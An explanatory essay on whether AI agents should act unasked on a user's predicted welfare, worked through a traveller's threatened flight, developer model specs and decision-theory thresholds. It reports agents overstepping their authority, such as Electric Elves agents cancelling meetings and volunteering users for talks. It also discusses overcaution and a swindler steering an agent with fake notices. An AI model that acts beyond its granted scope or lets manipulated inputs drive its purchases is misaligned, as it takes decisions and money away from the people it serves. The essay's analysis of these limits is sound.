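# Should AI agents act on predicted user welfare without being asked?

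## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on a user's predicted welfare?

An AI agent is a computer system that can take actions as well as answer questions. Today it is usually a large language model with access to other software, which lets it send a message, move a meeting, delete a file or pay a bill. It usually does these things because somebody told it to, but an agent that can read a person's email and calendar will sometimes have reason to predict that an action nobody asked for would leave that person better off. The agent acts on predicted welfare when it takes the action because of that prediction. It could instead suggest the action, ask first or do nothing, and choosing among these options involves decision theory, ethics and law as well as software design.

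The question became practical in autumn 2026, when Meta launched Muse, which can control a user's email and calendar (Albergotti, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents".

### A flight in the morning

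Suppose a woman has gone to bed early because she flies out in the morning to give a talk. Her AI agent has access to her email, calendar and payment card. During the night it sees a storm warning and a notice that the incoming aircraft has not left its last airport, and it predicts that the airline will probably cancel her flight. Later flights are filling up, and the agent could rebook her now. She has said nothing about rebooking, and her phone is on silent.

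The traveller is the agent's *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts. A personal agent's principal is usually the user, although an employer who supplies the agent may also be a principal. The agent's *scope of authority* is the set of actions she has permitted it to take, which is narrower than the set of actions its access makes possible. She gave the agent her card to pay for things she ordered, but it could also use the card for a purchase she never thought of.

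*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that take the initiative, uses a "permission ledger" to separate an agent's authority from its guesses. The ledger records what the user has authorised, for which purposes and until when, and only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change it. Even if the agent correctly guesses that she would be willing to let it rebook, that guess does not extend what she has permitted.

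Rebooking her would be an *unrequested action*, meaning one the agent chooses itself when neither her instructions nor a standing rule of hers calls for it. It would also be a *consequential action*, meaning one that changes something outside the conversation that she would care about. An unrequested action can still be authorised. If she had once told the agent to change her travel bookings whenever it saw fit, she would have given it a *standing permission*, which is advance consent to a whole class of actions, and this would cover tonight's rebooking.

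### Silent, ask, assist, act

Tang and colleagues give an agent four options at any moment. It can stay silent, ask a question, assist by offering something the user is free to reject, or act by changing something in the outside world. On the night of the storm, the agent would be asking if it rang the traveller to find out whether she wants a later flight. It would be assisting if it left her a message with the best alternatives and a draft booking she could confirm with one tap, and acting if it booked the seat itself.

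While it stays silent, the agent keeps watching the weather and can still step in later, and Tang and colleagues count that possibility as part of the value of staying silent. It can also do much of the work without showing it to the user. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of prepare, suggest and execute, where preparing means gathering material without presenting it or changing anything. In one of the paper's examples, the agent works out a flight rebooking while the user sleeps, gets approval the next morning and only then books. That is a good plan if a seat is still available in the morning, but the hard case is when all the seats are gone by then.

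The proactive agent described in *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mostly assists the user. In the paper's example, the agent notices an email from John proposing a meeting at a coffee shop, offers to schedule it, and does so once the user says yes. A purely reactive agent would have waited for the user to read the email and ask it to schedule the meeting.

Tang and colleagues advise against ranking the four options from timid to bold, because each has its own drawbacks. Asking a question reduces the agent's uncertainty but adds to the user's burden, which matters in the middle of the night. Offering help leaves the user in control, though it may steer her or teach her to rely on the agent too much. Acting saves her the most effort but raises the problems of whether the agent has permission, how to undo its mistakes, and who is responsible for them.

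Any of the three visible options can be what Tang and colleagues call a proactive service intervention. Their definition has four conditions:

- The system introduces something that the user's request or an earlier rule did not already entail, such as a new goal, a moment for stepping in, a question or a commitment to some outside action.
- It has a real alternative, such as silence. An alert that the system has to send whatever happens does not qualify.
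- It chooses on the basis of its beliefs about the user's aims, the circumstances and the consequences.
- Its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses, or a benefit to a task they share.

Rebooking the flight meets all four conditions, and so does waking the traveller to ask. The condition about benefit requires only that the traveller's benefit be one of the agent's objectives, so an agent whose maker earned a commission on every rebooking could still meet it.

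### Details, rules and information

Some agent actions resemble unrequested action but raise fewer difficulties. Suppose the traveller had told the agent before going to bed to put her on the first flight after the storm. The agent would still have to choose a seat, but that is a detail of a task she requested, and Tang and colleagues leave such details out of their definition. What counts as a detail depends on how broadly one reads the request. The traveller did ask the agent weeks ago to book the morning flight. On a narrow reading, that task ended when the ticket arrived, but on a broad reading she wanted the agent to get her to the talk, so the task is still running and rebooking is a detail of it. An agent that reads every request broadly will never consider its actions unrequested, which is a reason to distrust the broad reading when the agent is about to spend someone's money.

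Rules that the user set earlier also separate requested from unrequested actions. Tang and colleagues do not count a timer going off as a proactive decision, because the user fixed its trigger in advance. The same would hold if the traveller had told the agent to take the next available flight whenever an airline cancels on her. But the airline has not cancelled yet. If the agent rebooks on a forecast, the action is unrequested, because the agent is following what it takes to be the rule's purpose rather than the rule itself.

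Volunteering information is harder to classify. If the agent decides by itself to tell the traveller about the storm, that is an assisting intervention under Tang and colleagues' definition. It is not an unrequested consequential action, because it leaves her booking and her power to decide unchanged. The message can still wake her, and which flights it lists, and in what order, may affect which one she picks. But a badly judged rebooking can do more harm than a badly judged message, since she could lose the flight she had rather than some sleep.

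### What "better off" could mean

*Predicted welfare* is the agent's forecast of how much better or worse off an action will leave the user. This forecast requires a standard for "better off", and the available standards conflict. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions from AI that follows the person's intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences or interests. He also asks whether an agent should do what its user intends or what is good for the user. An agent that acts unasked has no instruction to follow, but it can still go by what the user wishes now, what she would wish if she were informed, or what is good for her regardless of her wishes.

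With a few more details, the traveller's case shows how these can lead an agent to act differently. When she booked, she turned down every route with a connection, and she fell asleep wanting the direct morning flight. An agent that goes by her present wishes leaves the booking alone. If she knew about the storm, she would take a connection, because it is now the only way to reach the talk. An agent that goes by her informed wishes therefore rebooks her. Her email also shows that she has a fever, that her doctor told her to stay at home, and that she refused the organisers' offer of a video link. An agent that goes by what is good for her regardless of her wishes might cancel the trip and accept the video link on her behalf, which could be better for her health.

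People leave evidence of their present wishes in what they write and choose, but those wishes can rest on a mistake, in this case the belief that the plane will leave. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences may be underspecified, harmful or adaptive (people sometimes limit what they want to what they can get), and that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. Someone who favours present wishes could answer that the traveller really wants to give her talk, and that the direct flight was only a means to it. That seems fair, but the agent then has to work out which of her wishes are the real ones, and it can hardly do that without considering what she would say if she knew more.

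The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* discusses cases in which what a person wants may not be best for them. In one, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood gets the chance to work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of either life, so his preference, though sincere, is poor evidence of which life would be best for him. This is an argument for relying on informed wishes, but information does not resolve every case. In another, made famous by John Rawls, a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some people accept that if she is informed and not suffering from some neurosis, counting grass is the best life for her. Those who reject this have a reason to think that some things are good or bad for people regardless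 of what they want.

On a strict version of the informed-wishes view, satisfying a wish benefits a person only if she actually has that wish. The traveller wants to give her talk, so rebooking serves a wish she has. Signing her up for a pottery class that she would want if she had ever thought about it does not benefit her on this version, however good the prediction, because she doesn't yet have that wish. Telling her about the class might benefit her, because she could then form the wish.

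Some theories of welfare hold that what is good for people doesn't depend on what they want. Hedonists say it is pleasure, and others propose a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. The common objection to such lists is that they are élitist, since they may include things that a person neither wants nor enjoys. One response is that the listed goods benefit people only when they want or enjoy them. Another is to add autonomy to the list, so that running one's life by one's own informed choices is itself part of living well. If that is right, every unasked action involves a loss that the agent should include in its forecast: the traveller loses the chance to decide for herself, even when the agent picks exactly the flight she would have picked.

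None of these theories settles whether an agent may act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a person can hold a highly élitist view of what makes a life go well and still forbid all paternalistic interference. So even if the agent could predict perfectly that the traveller would be better off in bed, it might still not be permitted to cancel her trip.

People who build agents tend to work with something easier to observe than welfare. Lu and colleagues train their agent to maximise the rate at which users accept its proposals, and they score silence as correct when the user needed no help. Tang and colleagues warn that acceptance is evidence to interpret, not automatically something to maximise, and their model uses outcomes that the user endorses instead. *Endorsement* here means the user's approval of an action once she knows about it, whether before or after the agent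 acts. It is close to informed wishes, and it is practical because someone can ask the user for it. The two can still differ. For example, a woman who wakes up to find that an agent has moved her to a connecting flight may approve partly because her old seat is gone.

### Changing the story

Even with the standard of welfare fixed, small changes to the traveller's situation alter what seems reasonable. If she is visiting friends for the weekend, a cancellation would lose her an afternoon or so, and an agent seems to have little reason to spend her money on another flight while she sleeps. If she is flying to see her dying father, the last seat on the later flight may be worth almost anything to her. But higher stakes also make a mistaken switch worse, because if the original flight leaves on time after all, the agent has moved her to one that may arrive too late.

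*Reversibility* describes who can undo an action's effects, until when, and how fully, quickly and cheaply. If the airline lets the traveller hold a refundable seat on a later flight alongside her original ticket, taking that seat does little harm. Exchanging the ticket is harder to undo, because the airline may sell her old seat within minutes. If the refund period for the later seat ends before she wakes, only the agent can undo that purchase.

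If the agent can reach her in time, it has little excuse for buying the seat before asking. She may be reachable even with her phone silenced, since it may still ring for a repeated call, or her husband may be awake in the next room. But she may have told the agent not to wake her before the talk, in which case even asking would go against her request. And if nobody answers, another passenger may take the last seat while the agent waits.

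## What do AI developers tell their models to do?

If nobody answers and the last seat is about to be taken, what the agent does next depends partly on the company that made its model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document on how they want their models to behave, which can differ from what the models do. The documents cover a huge range of tasks, so applying them to one traveller and one storm takes some interpretation.

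### OpenAI's rule of October 2025

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company has since revised, has a plain rule on unrequested actions. An agent with a complex task must share with the user a clear understanding of its "scope of autonomy", which covers which sub-goals it may pursue, what it may spend or otherwise affect, and when it has to stop and ask. The agent must then stay inside that scope unless the user or developer approves a new one. OpenAI added that "no exceptions apply", even if an action outside the scope seems to be in the user's best interest.

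In one of the document's examples, a user asks the assistant to plan a business trip to London and book it through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant summarizes its understanding of the job and asks whether to go ahead. Its summary lists flights from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf, airport transfers, a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish.

Every scope must include a time limit, after which the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Even if the traveller's original request is read broadly, a scope for booking a ticket weeks ago would have run out by now. When a wider scope would substantially improve the result, the agent must tell the user and seek approval. So it calls her, and if she doesn't answer, it lets the seat go.

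OpenAI gave this rule its highest level of authority, root, which neither users nor developers can override. The lower levels are system, developer and user rules, followed by guidelines, which a user can override just by the way she talks. The traveller therefore cannot waive this rule, even though it protects her, but she can widen the agent's scope. For example, she could tell it to replace any threatened flight for up to $600 until the end of the month. Telling it to do whatever it thinks best indefinitely would not be enough, because a scope needs limits and an end. OpenAI suggested recording these in a structured form, with fields for the tools allowed, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that software can check whether the agent stays within them.

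OpenAI's 2025 document tells the model to look for the intent behind an instruction rather than obey it literally. To avoid asking trivial questions, the model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants. But it may not use its understanding of a user's aims to pursue goals that the user's instructions neither state nor logically require. In one example, a user is in a difficult situation with a peer. The assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer, but "in no circumstances" should it message the peer on its own to resolve the matter.

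OpenAI applies the same restriction to its own goal of benefiting humanity. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. The reason it gives is respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The 2025 document also bars the model from pursuing revenue for its maker as an end in itself, which would rule out an agent that rebooks travellers partly for the commission.

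Within the agreed scope, the agent should keep side effects small and prefer those that are easy to reverse, especially by the agent itself. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead. This standard only helps the agent choose among actions the user has already permitted. By this standard, buying a refundable seat is better than exchanging the ticket, but the traveller has not permitted the agent to buy any second seat.

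### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 the company replaced this text. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it did so because models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Taken alone, the point about good judgement might encourage an agent to buy the seat.

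The revision has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. These two values could conflict in the case of the sleeping traveller, since care is a reason to do something about the storm while agency is a reason to leave the decision to her.

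*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage in which OpenAI addresses this question. OpenAI wrote that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases its users did not anticipate, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its judgement for theirs and risks paternalism. GPT, as the revision now calls the model, should therefore consider how a user might respond to new information or a chance to reconsider. If a user might regret sending an angry email, GPT can raise that with her, but it must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made.

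This directly answers an agent that goes by informed wishes. The agent may be right that the traveller would take a connection if she knew about the storm, but she still hasn't decided to take one. The passage also explains why an agent doesn't gain authority as its predictions improve, which the 2025 rule only asserted. Even a perfect forecast of her decision would not be a decision she had made. An agent that follows this passage would therefore not buy the seat merely because it expected her to approve, whatever has become of the words "no exceptions apply". Mowshowitz, working from a comparison of the two versions, considers them philosophically and practically similar. He also reports that when GPT sees a new opportunity the user might want, it should check with her.

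One of OpenAI's five values, supporting people's ability to choose, is also a reason to act. If the agent puts a refundable hold on the seat, the traveller wakes up with a choice she would otherwise have lost. She could still decline the seat, so the agent would not be treating its prediction as her decision. I think this is the strongest argument for acting under the new text, although the hold charges her card without her agreement.

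The revision also has a new subsection on memories and other context, which an agent with access to someone's email has plenty of. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), GPT should not use what it knows about a person merely because the information is available, and it should consider whether the information is out of date or easy to misread. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and it should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference. The traveller turned down connecting flights when she booked, but that is weak evidence that she would refuse one during a storm. Preferences that GPT infers from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. If she had told the agent never to put her on a connection, it could not do so because her emails show how much the talk means to her.

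An agent may also know things about the user that it should not share with other people. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes OpenAI's example of a user who tells ChatGPT about her pregnancy in one conversation and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message must not reveal the pregnancy. By the same reasoning, an agent that warns the conference organisers about the storm should not mention the traveller's fever.

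OpenAI moved its main principle on side effects from root level down to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but passes on an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. That seems right in the traveller's case, since under the old text she could already have agreed to a scope that left the agent free to waste a fare. A related rule, at root level, requires GPT to treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent therefore cannot excuse a purchase by saying it thought the whole night was a simulation. The 2025 text had a similar sentence about treating side effects as real.

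Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This seems true of an example that KIberblick reports, in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first when the bank details on a bill have changed. New bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, money sent to a thief is hard to recover, and most bills can wait a day, so the agent should ask under almost any principle. A harder example would be an electricity company that changes its bank details and threatens to cut off the supply at midnight, because waiting would also be risky, as it is in the example of the traveller's storm.

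### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) to train its model Claude. The company generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement rather than impose strict rules, though it keeps a few "hard constraints" for things Claude should never do.

To be helpful, Claude has to attend to what a person is asking for, the deeper goal behind the request, and the unstated standards she would expect it to meet. It also has to respect her right to make decisions about her own life and give weight to her long-term wellbeing. The traveller asked for a direct morning flight and her deeper goal is to give the talk, but staying in bed might be best for her wellbeing. The constitution has no formula for combining these considerations. Claude is supposed to find the most plausible interpretation of what she wants and balance the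 other considerations.

One of its examples is close to the traveller's case. A programmer asks Claude to fix a bug, and Claude notices others. The programmer probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" the other bugs. The threatened flight is rather like one of those bugs, which suggests that the agent should tell the traveller about it without changing the booking. But "not necessarily" doesn't rule out a fix, so if the second bug is a misspelt word on the next line, Claude could presumably correct it and say so. Claude has to judge whether booking a refundable seat is more like correcting the misspelt word or rewriting the program.

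Anthropic wants Claude's care for users to extend to their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". To tell care from paternalism, Claude can draw on what people already know about being a good presence in someone's life, including that people tend to see moralising as disrespectful and honesty as caring. In the constitution's modest example of attention to wellbeing, a user says that her boss will fire her unless the code works, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. An agent with that attitude might remind the traveller what her doctor said, but cancelling her trip would go much further.

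The constitution also warns against both too much initiative and too little. Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Yet Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe", and that the risks of excessive caution are as real as the risks of harm. By this standard, an agent that rang the traveller about every gate change would be a poor assistant, and the missed talk would count against an agent that let the last seat go out of caution. OpenAI similarly worried in 2025 that users who must confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of confirming everything.

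If the traveller could not be reached, Claude might place a free, refundable hold because it judged that she would obviously want one, or it might decline because the card is hers and she has not offered it for this. Both seem defensible readings of the constitution. Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on agents in future, which would help in cases like this.

### Microsoft's draft code

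Microsoft joined the other two on 14 September 2026 with a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft wants the code to guide development from 2027 onward.

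According to Revell, the draft's aim is for humans to keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That is a much larger matter than whether an agent may buy a seat, which the aim alone doesn't settle. If the same emphasis on human control extends to small purchases, it favours leaving the decision to the traveller. It counts most clearly against an agent that gets around a spending limit she has set, and is less help if she never set one.

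### A fixed rule or case-by-case judgement

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on most of what the agent should do that night. It should watch for trouble, tell the traveller what it finds, and accept her decision even if it thinks she is making a mistake. They differ mainly on whether the agent may buy the refundable seat when it can't reach her. OpenAI's 2025 rule forbids the purchase, while Anthropic leaves it to Claude's judgment.

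Askell and colleagues write that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to identify, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. But nobody can anticipate every situation, so a rule can produce a bad result where it no longer serves its purpose. Judgement can adapt to such cases, but it is harder to predict and evaluate. For the traveller, predictability is valuable in itself, because a fixed rule lets her go to sleep knowing that her agent won't spend money she hasn't authorised. If the agent uses judgement instead, she has to guess what it will consider worth buying.

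Anthropic has also found that training Claude in even a narrow behaviour can change the model's broader understanding of what it is. A model that must always recommend professional help, even when this does the person no good, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Perhaps an agent that must always let the seat go would learn something similar. But Anthropic objects largely to unexplained rules, and a developer can explain this one. The explanation in the 2026 passage on predictions is that the decision belongs to the user, and the agent's forecast of it is no substitute.

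*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's response to an earlier version of the spec, argued that a purely "deontological" approach, meaning one that relies on rules of conduct, seems doomed once models become capable enough. This worry has some force against rules in general, since more capable agents will meet more situations that no rule-writer foresaw. It has less force against a rule that tells the agent to ask the user in those situations, because asking usually causes only a delay. The delay does harm when the matter is urgent and the user can't answer, for example because she is asleep. She can prevent some of that harm by agreeing in advance to let the agent do more without asking.

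Anthropic's criteria for using rules also favour a rule for many unrequested purchases. The company recommends firm rules where errors are severe, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would reward manipulation. Buying a refundable seat by mistake is not a severe error, but manipulation is a serious concern. Both companies tell their models not to obey instructions in emails or on web pages. But a swindler who knows that an agent acts on predicted welfare doesn't need to give it an instruction. A convincing notice that the flight is in trouble, with a link to the last remaining seats, might convince the agent that buying one would be good for her. An agent that needed her approval would at least show her the notice first.

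Even the strictest of these rules leaves much to the agent's judgement. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the agent may not pay for the seat on its own, but it must still decide whether a cancellation is likely enough to justify waking her at three in the morning.

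## When does acting unasked beat asking or waiting?

Whether to wake her depends on how likely she is to want the new booking, what a mistake in either direction would cost her, and how long the seat will last. Decision theory, which studies choice under uncertainty, combines such things by giving each option an expected value, meaning the average of its possible results with the likelier ones counting for more. For the traveller, five quantities are enough to start with:

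- *p* is the chance that she would endorse the booking once she knew about it.
- *B* is the benefit to her if she would endorse it.
- *L* is her loss if she would not.
- *c* is the cost of asking her, such as a broken night's sleep.
- *d* is the part of the benefit that disappears while the agent waits for her answer.

Nobody can price a missed talk to the dollar, but round figures are enough to show which of these quantities decide the matter.

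### Acting, asking and doing nothing

If the agent buys the seat without asking, the traveller gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. Doing nothing leaves her where she was, which counts as zero. Acting therefore beats doing nothing when

pB > (1 − p)L.

Suppose reaching the talk is worth $400 to her after she has paid for the seat, and an unwanted seat would cost her $250. The agent should then prefer buying to doing nothing whenever p is above 250/650, or about 38%. If p is 90%, buying has an expected value of $360 − $25 = $335.

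By this test alone, an agent that thought she would probably object could still spend her money, because 38% is less than half. But the test leaves out the option of asking her. If the agent asks and she answers correctly, it buys the seat only when she wants it. She then gains B − d with probability p, and she bears the cost c whatever she answers, so asking is worth p(B − d) − c. Setting this against the value of acting, pB appears on both sides and cancels. Asking beats acting when

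(1 − p)L > c + pd.

The left side is the expected loss from mistakes that a question would prevent, and the right side is the disturbance and delay the question would cause. B drops out because she gets the benefit whether or not the agent asks. A large benefit alone therefore doesn't justify skipping the question. An agent that buys without asking because she has so much to gain has compared buying only with doing nothing and overlooked the option of asking.

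Suppose a phone call would annoy her as much as losing $5, and nobody else wants the seat, so d is zero. The expected loss from acting is $25 and asking costs $5, so the agent should ask. If waiting would reduce her benefit by $30, asking would cost $5 + $27 = $32, which is more than $25, so the agent should buy the seat at once.

That $30 could represent a 7.5% chance that someone else takes the seat before she answers, since 7.5% of $400 is $30. The size of the benefit, B, therefore affects the comparison through d, but only to the extent that delay puts the benefit at risk. If the talk were worth $4,000 to her, the same risk would make d $300, and the agent should certainly not wait. But if the seat is safe until morning, the comparison is still $25 against $5, even for a $4,000 talk.

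The result with d = 30 is also close. Acting beats asking only if p is above 87.5%, so an agent that estimates p at 90% when it is really 85% will buy a seat it should have asked about. With d = 0, p has to be above 98%.

Waking someone at three in the morning may be much worse for her than losing $5. If it would leave her too tired to speak well, c might be $40. If the seat is sure to stay available until she answers, asking is then the best option for any p between 10% and 84%. Below that range the agent should do nothing, and above it the agent should buy the seat without waking her. This is rather uncomfortable, because the more weight the agent gives to her sleep, the readier it is to spend her money without asking. In this example, once c reaches about $154, asking is not the best option at any p.

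### Mistakes she can undo

L is lower when the purchase is cheap to undo. If the traveller can cancel the new seat for $20, and the seat will still be available when she answers, the expected loss from acting is $2. That is less than the $5 cost of asking, so the agent should buy the seat.

But she can cancel only if she notices the purchase before the refund period ends. If she notices in time in half of cases, an unwanted seat loses her $135 on average, since she loses $20 when she notices and $250 when she doesn't. The expected loss from acting is then $13.50, and the agent should ask. Buying is the better choice only if she notices in time in more than about 87% of cases. An agent that looks only at the airline's refund policy will therefore act too often, especially at night.

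### Waiting for news

Giving silence a value of zero assumes the agent must act now or never. In Tang and colleagues' model, an agent that stays silent can still step in later, so it intervenes only when some permitted action is worth more than waiting.

Suppose the agent is unsure only whether the plane will fly, and the airline will announce this at midnight. If the seat is sure to stay available until then, the agent can wait and buy it only if the airline cancels. Waiting is then worth 90% of $400, or $360, compared with $335 for buying now. Waiting remains better as long as the chance of losing the seat before midnight is below about 7%. Calling the traveller wouldn't settle the question, because she knows no more about the plane than the agent does.

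If the agent instead doubts that she would accept a connection, waiting for the midnight announcement won't help, but phoning her will. The single number p may not reflect this difference. An agent that is 90% sure should watch the weather if its remaining doubt is about the weather, and ask her if it is about her tastes. Tang and colleagues similarly argue that a question has no value as information if no possible answer would change the agent's beliefs, its authority or the value of its later options, though asking may still be polite.

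### Two assistants that used such rules

The comparison between acting, asking and waiting is much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings in Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. After making this estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment for her to check.

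Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acted and whether the user wanted it to. The expected values of acting and not acting are straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants help. If B is $400 and L is $250, the lines cross at 38%, as in the example. Asking adds a third line, which is usually above the line for acting when the user doesn't want help and below it when she does. This gives one threshold above which asking is better than not acting, and a higher one above which acting is better than asking.

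These thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar is more annoying, so the threshold for opening it rises. If she is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold falls. Users could also set the values or the thresholds. When LookOut could not determine which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week, following Horvitz's principle of "doing less" but doing it correctly when uncertain. An agent that can't determine which flight the traveller would prefer could similarly prepare a shortlist.

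If a user ignored its question, LookOut apologised and disappeared. That was a sensible default, since she could click an icon to get the calendar at any time. The sleeping traveller has no such option, so a better comparison for her is Electric Elves, a system that researchers at the University of Southern California used for over six months. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how each researcher had a software agent, Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk.

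At first, a Friday agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The team then had Friday decide for itself if the user didn't reply within five minutes. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he was unwilling to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each. The agents' judgement was no better after five minutes without a reply, but the time limit made them act on it.

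Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a plan that could pass control back and forth between Friday and the user. The plan was based on how good each one's decision was likely to be, when the user might reply, and how much more harmful delay became as the meeting approached. Friday could also allow more time for a decision, for example by delaying a meeting once by fifteen minutes.

Calling the traveller first, and buying the seat without her approval only if she doesn't answer, can be better than buying it immediately. The call saves her the loss from an unwanted seat whenever she answers and says no. If the seat will still be available after the call, calling is worthwhile when the chance that she answers is above one in five, because that chance multiplied by the $25 expected loss then exceeds the $5 cost of the call. So even an agent with full authority to buy the seat should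 normally call first.

The figure for c is harder to obtain than this arithmetic suggests. According to Tao An's survey of always-on assistants, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, researchers between 1999 and 2017 worked out rigorously how much harm interruptions do, but had no capable agents to apply this to. Recent researchers have the agents but have rediscovered only parts of that harm, such as false alarms or mental load. In mobile health, researchers can randomise when an app prompts its users and measure the effect on an agreed outcome. General assistants have no such outcome, so it is hard to train or test them on when to interrupt.

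### A price for taking over the decision

The calculations so far treat a purchase the traveller would have endorsed as a complete success, which leaves out whatever she loses by not deciding for herself. A study of 30 participants by Oh and colleagues provides some evidence of such a loss. Participants' trust fell sharply after an agent went further than they wanted just once, even though the task turned out correctly.

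One way to include this is a fixed cost, *k*, that applies whenever the agent acts unasked. Acting is then worth pB − (1 − p)L − k, and asking beats acting when

(1 − p)L + k > c + pd.

With k at $10, all four versions of the example come out in favour of asking:

| Situation | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better option | Better option if k is $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seat is safe until she answers | $25 | $5 | Ask | Ask ($35 against $5) |
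| Waiting costs $30 of the benefit | $25 | $32 | Act | Ask ($35 against $32) |
| The seat is safe and she can undo the purchase for $20 | $2 | $5 | Act | Ask ($12 against $5) |
| The same, but she notices in time only half the time | $13.50 | $5 | Ask | Ask ($23.50 against $5) |

When waiting costs $30, a k of just over $7 is enough to make asking better than acting, and when she can undo the purchase, just over $3 is enough. So if acting and asking are otherwise almost equally good, asking is better for someone who cares even modestly about making her own decisions.

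The size of k, the cost to her of having the decision taken over, matters much less when the agent can't reach her at all. The agent can then either buy the seat, worth $335 before subtracting k, or let it go, and it should leave her without a flight only if k is more than $335. The true cost surely varies too. It is probably larger for cancelling her trip than for choosing an aisle seat, and close to zero for someone who would be glad never to hear about travel arrangements.

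### Permission as a limit

If going beyond the user's permission were just another term to subtract, like k, a good enough prediction could always outweigh it. Some models of proactive agents work roughly this way. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has its assistant maximise the help it gives minus a weighted penalty for intruding, with no separate condition for permission. That may not matter much when an assistant is explaining a term during a meeting, but it would matter if the same formula governed the traveller's card. If a designer set a $300 penalty for every unauthorised purchase and the traveller were out of reach, buying the seat would still come out $35 ahead.

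Tang and colleagues reject this approach. They write that authorisation "cannot be only a soft penalty that sufficiently large utility can offset". In their model, the agent first discards every action that its record of permissions doesn't cover, along with any action that has more than a small chance of severe loss, even if the user has authorised it. It then chooses the most valuable action left. So even if the traveller had allowed rebooking in general, the agent could not choose a fare that might leave her unable to pay her rent. The agent may always stay silent, and it can be permitted to ask for authority even when it isn't permitted to make the purchase.

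If the agent has no authority to buy the seat, it only has to decide whether asking is worth the disturbance, not whether acting would be better. Asking is worth it when p(B − d) exceeds c. A yes would also give the agent authority as well as information, a benefit the earlier formulas left out, so even an agent that is 99.9% sure of her answer has a reason to ask.

Under the limit, the agent gives up a purchase with an expected value of $335 every night that the traveller is out of reach and has given no standing permission. Someone who cares only about expected welfare could reasonably call that a waste. But every figure in the calculation is the agent's own estimate. An agent that considers hundreds of possible favours will overestimate the benefit of some of them, and those are the favours whose estimated benefit is most likely to exceed the penalty. A penalty therefore fails most often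 where the agent is most mistaken. A limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of the benefit.

Experience with Electric Elves supports the same conclusion. Its agent, Friday, weighed costs and benefits, but some users wanted guarantees that it would leave particular decisions to them. Scerri and colleagues added constraints that let users forbid or require an action regardless of the calculation.

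### Why a machine might want to be stopped

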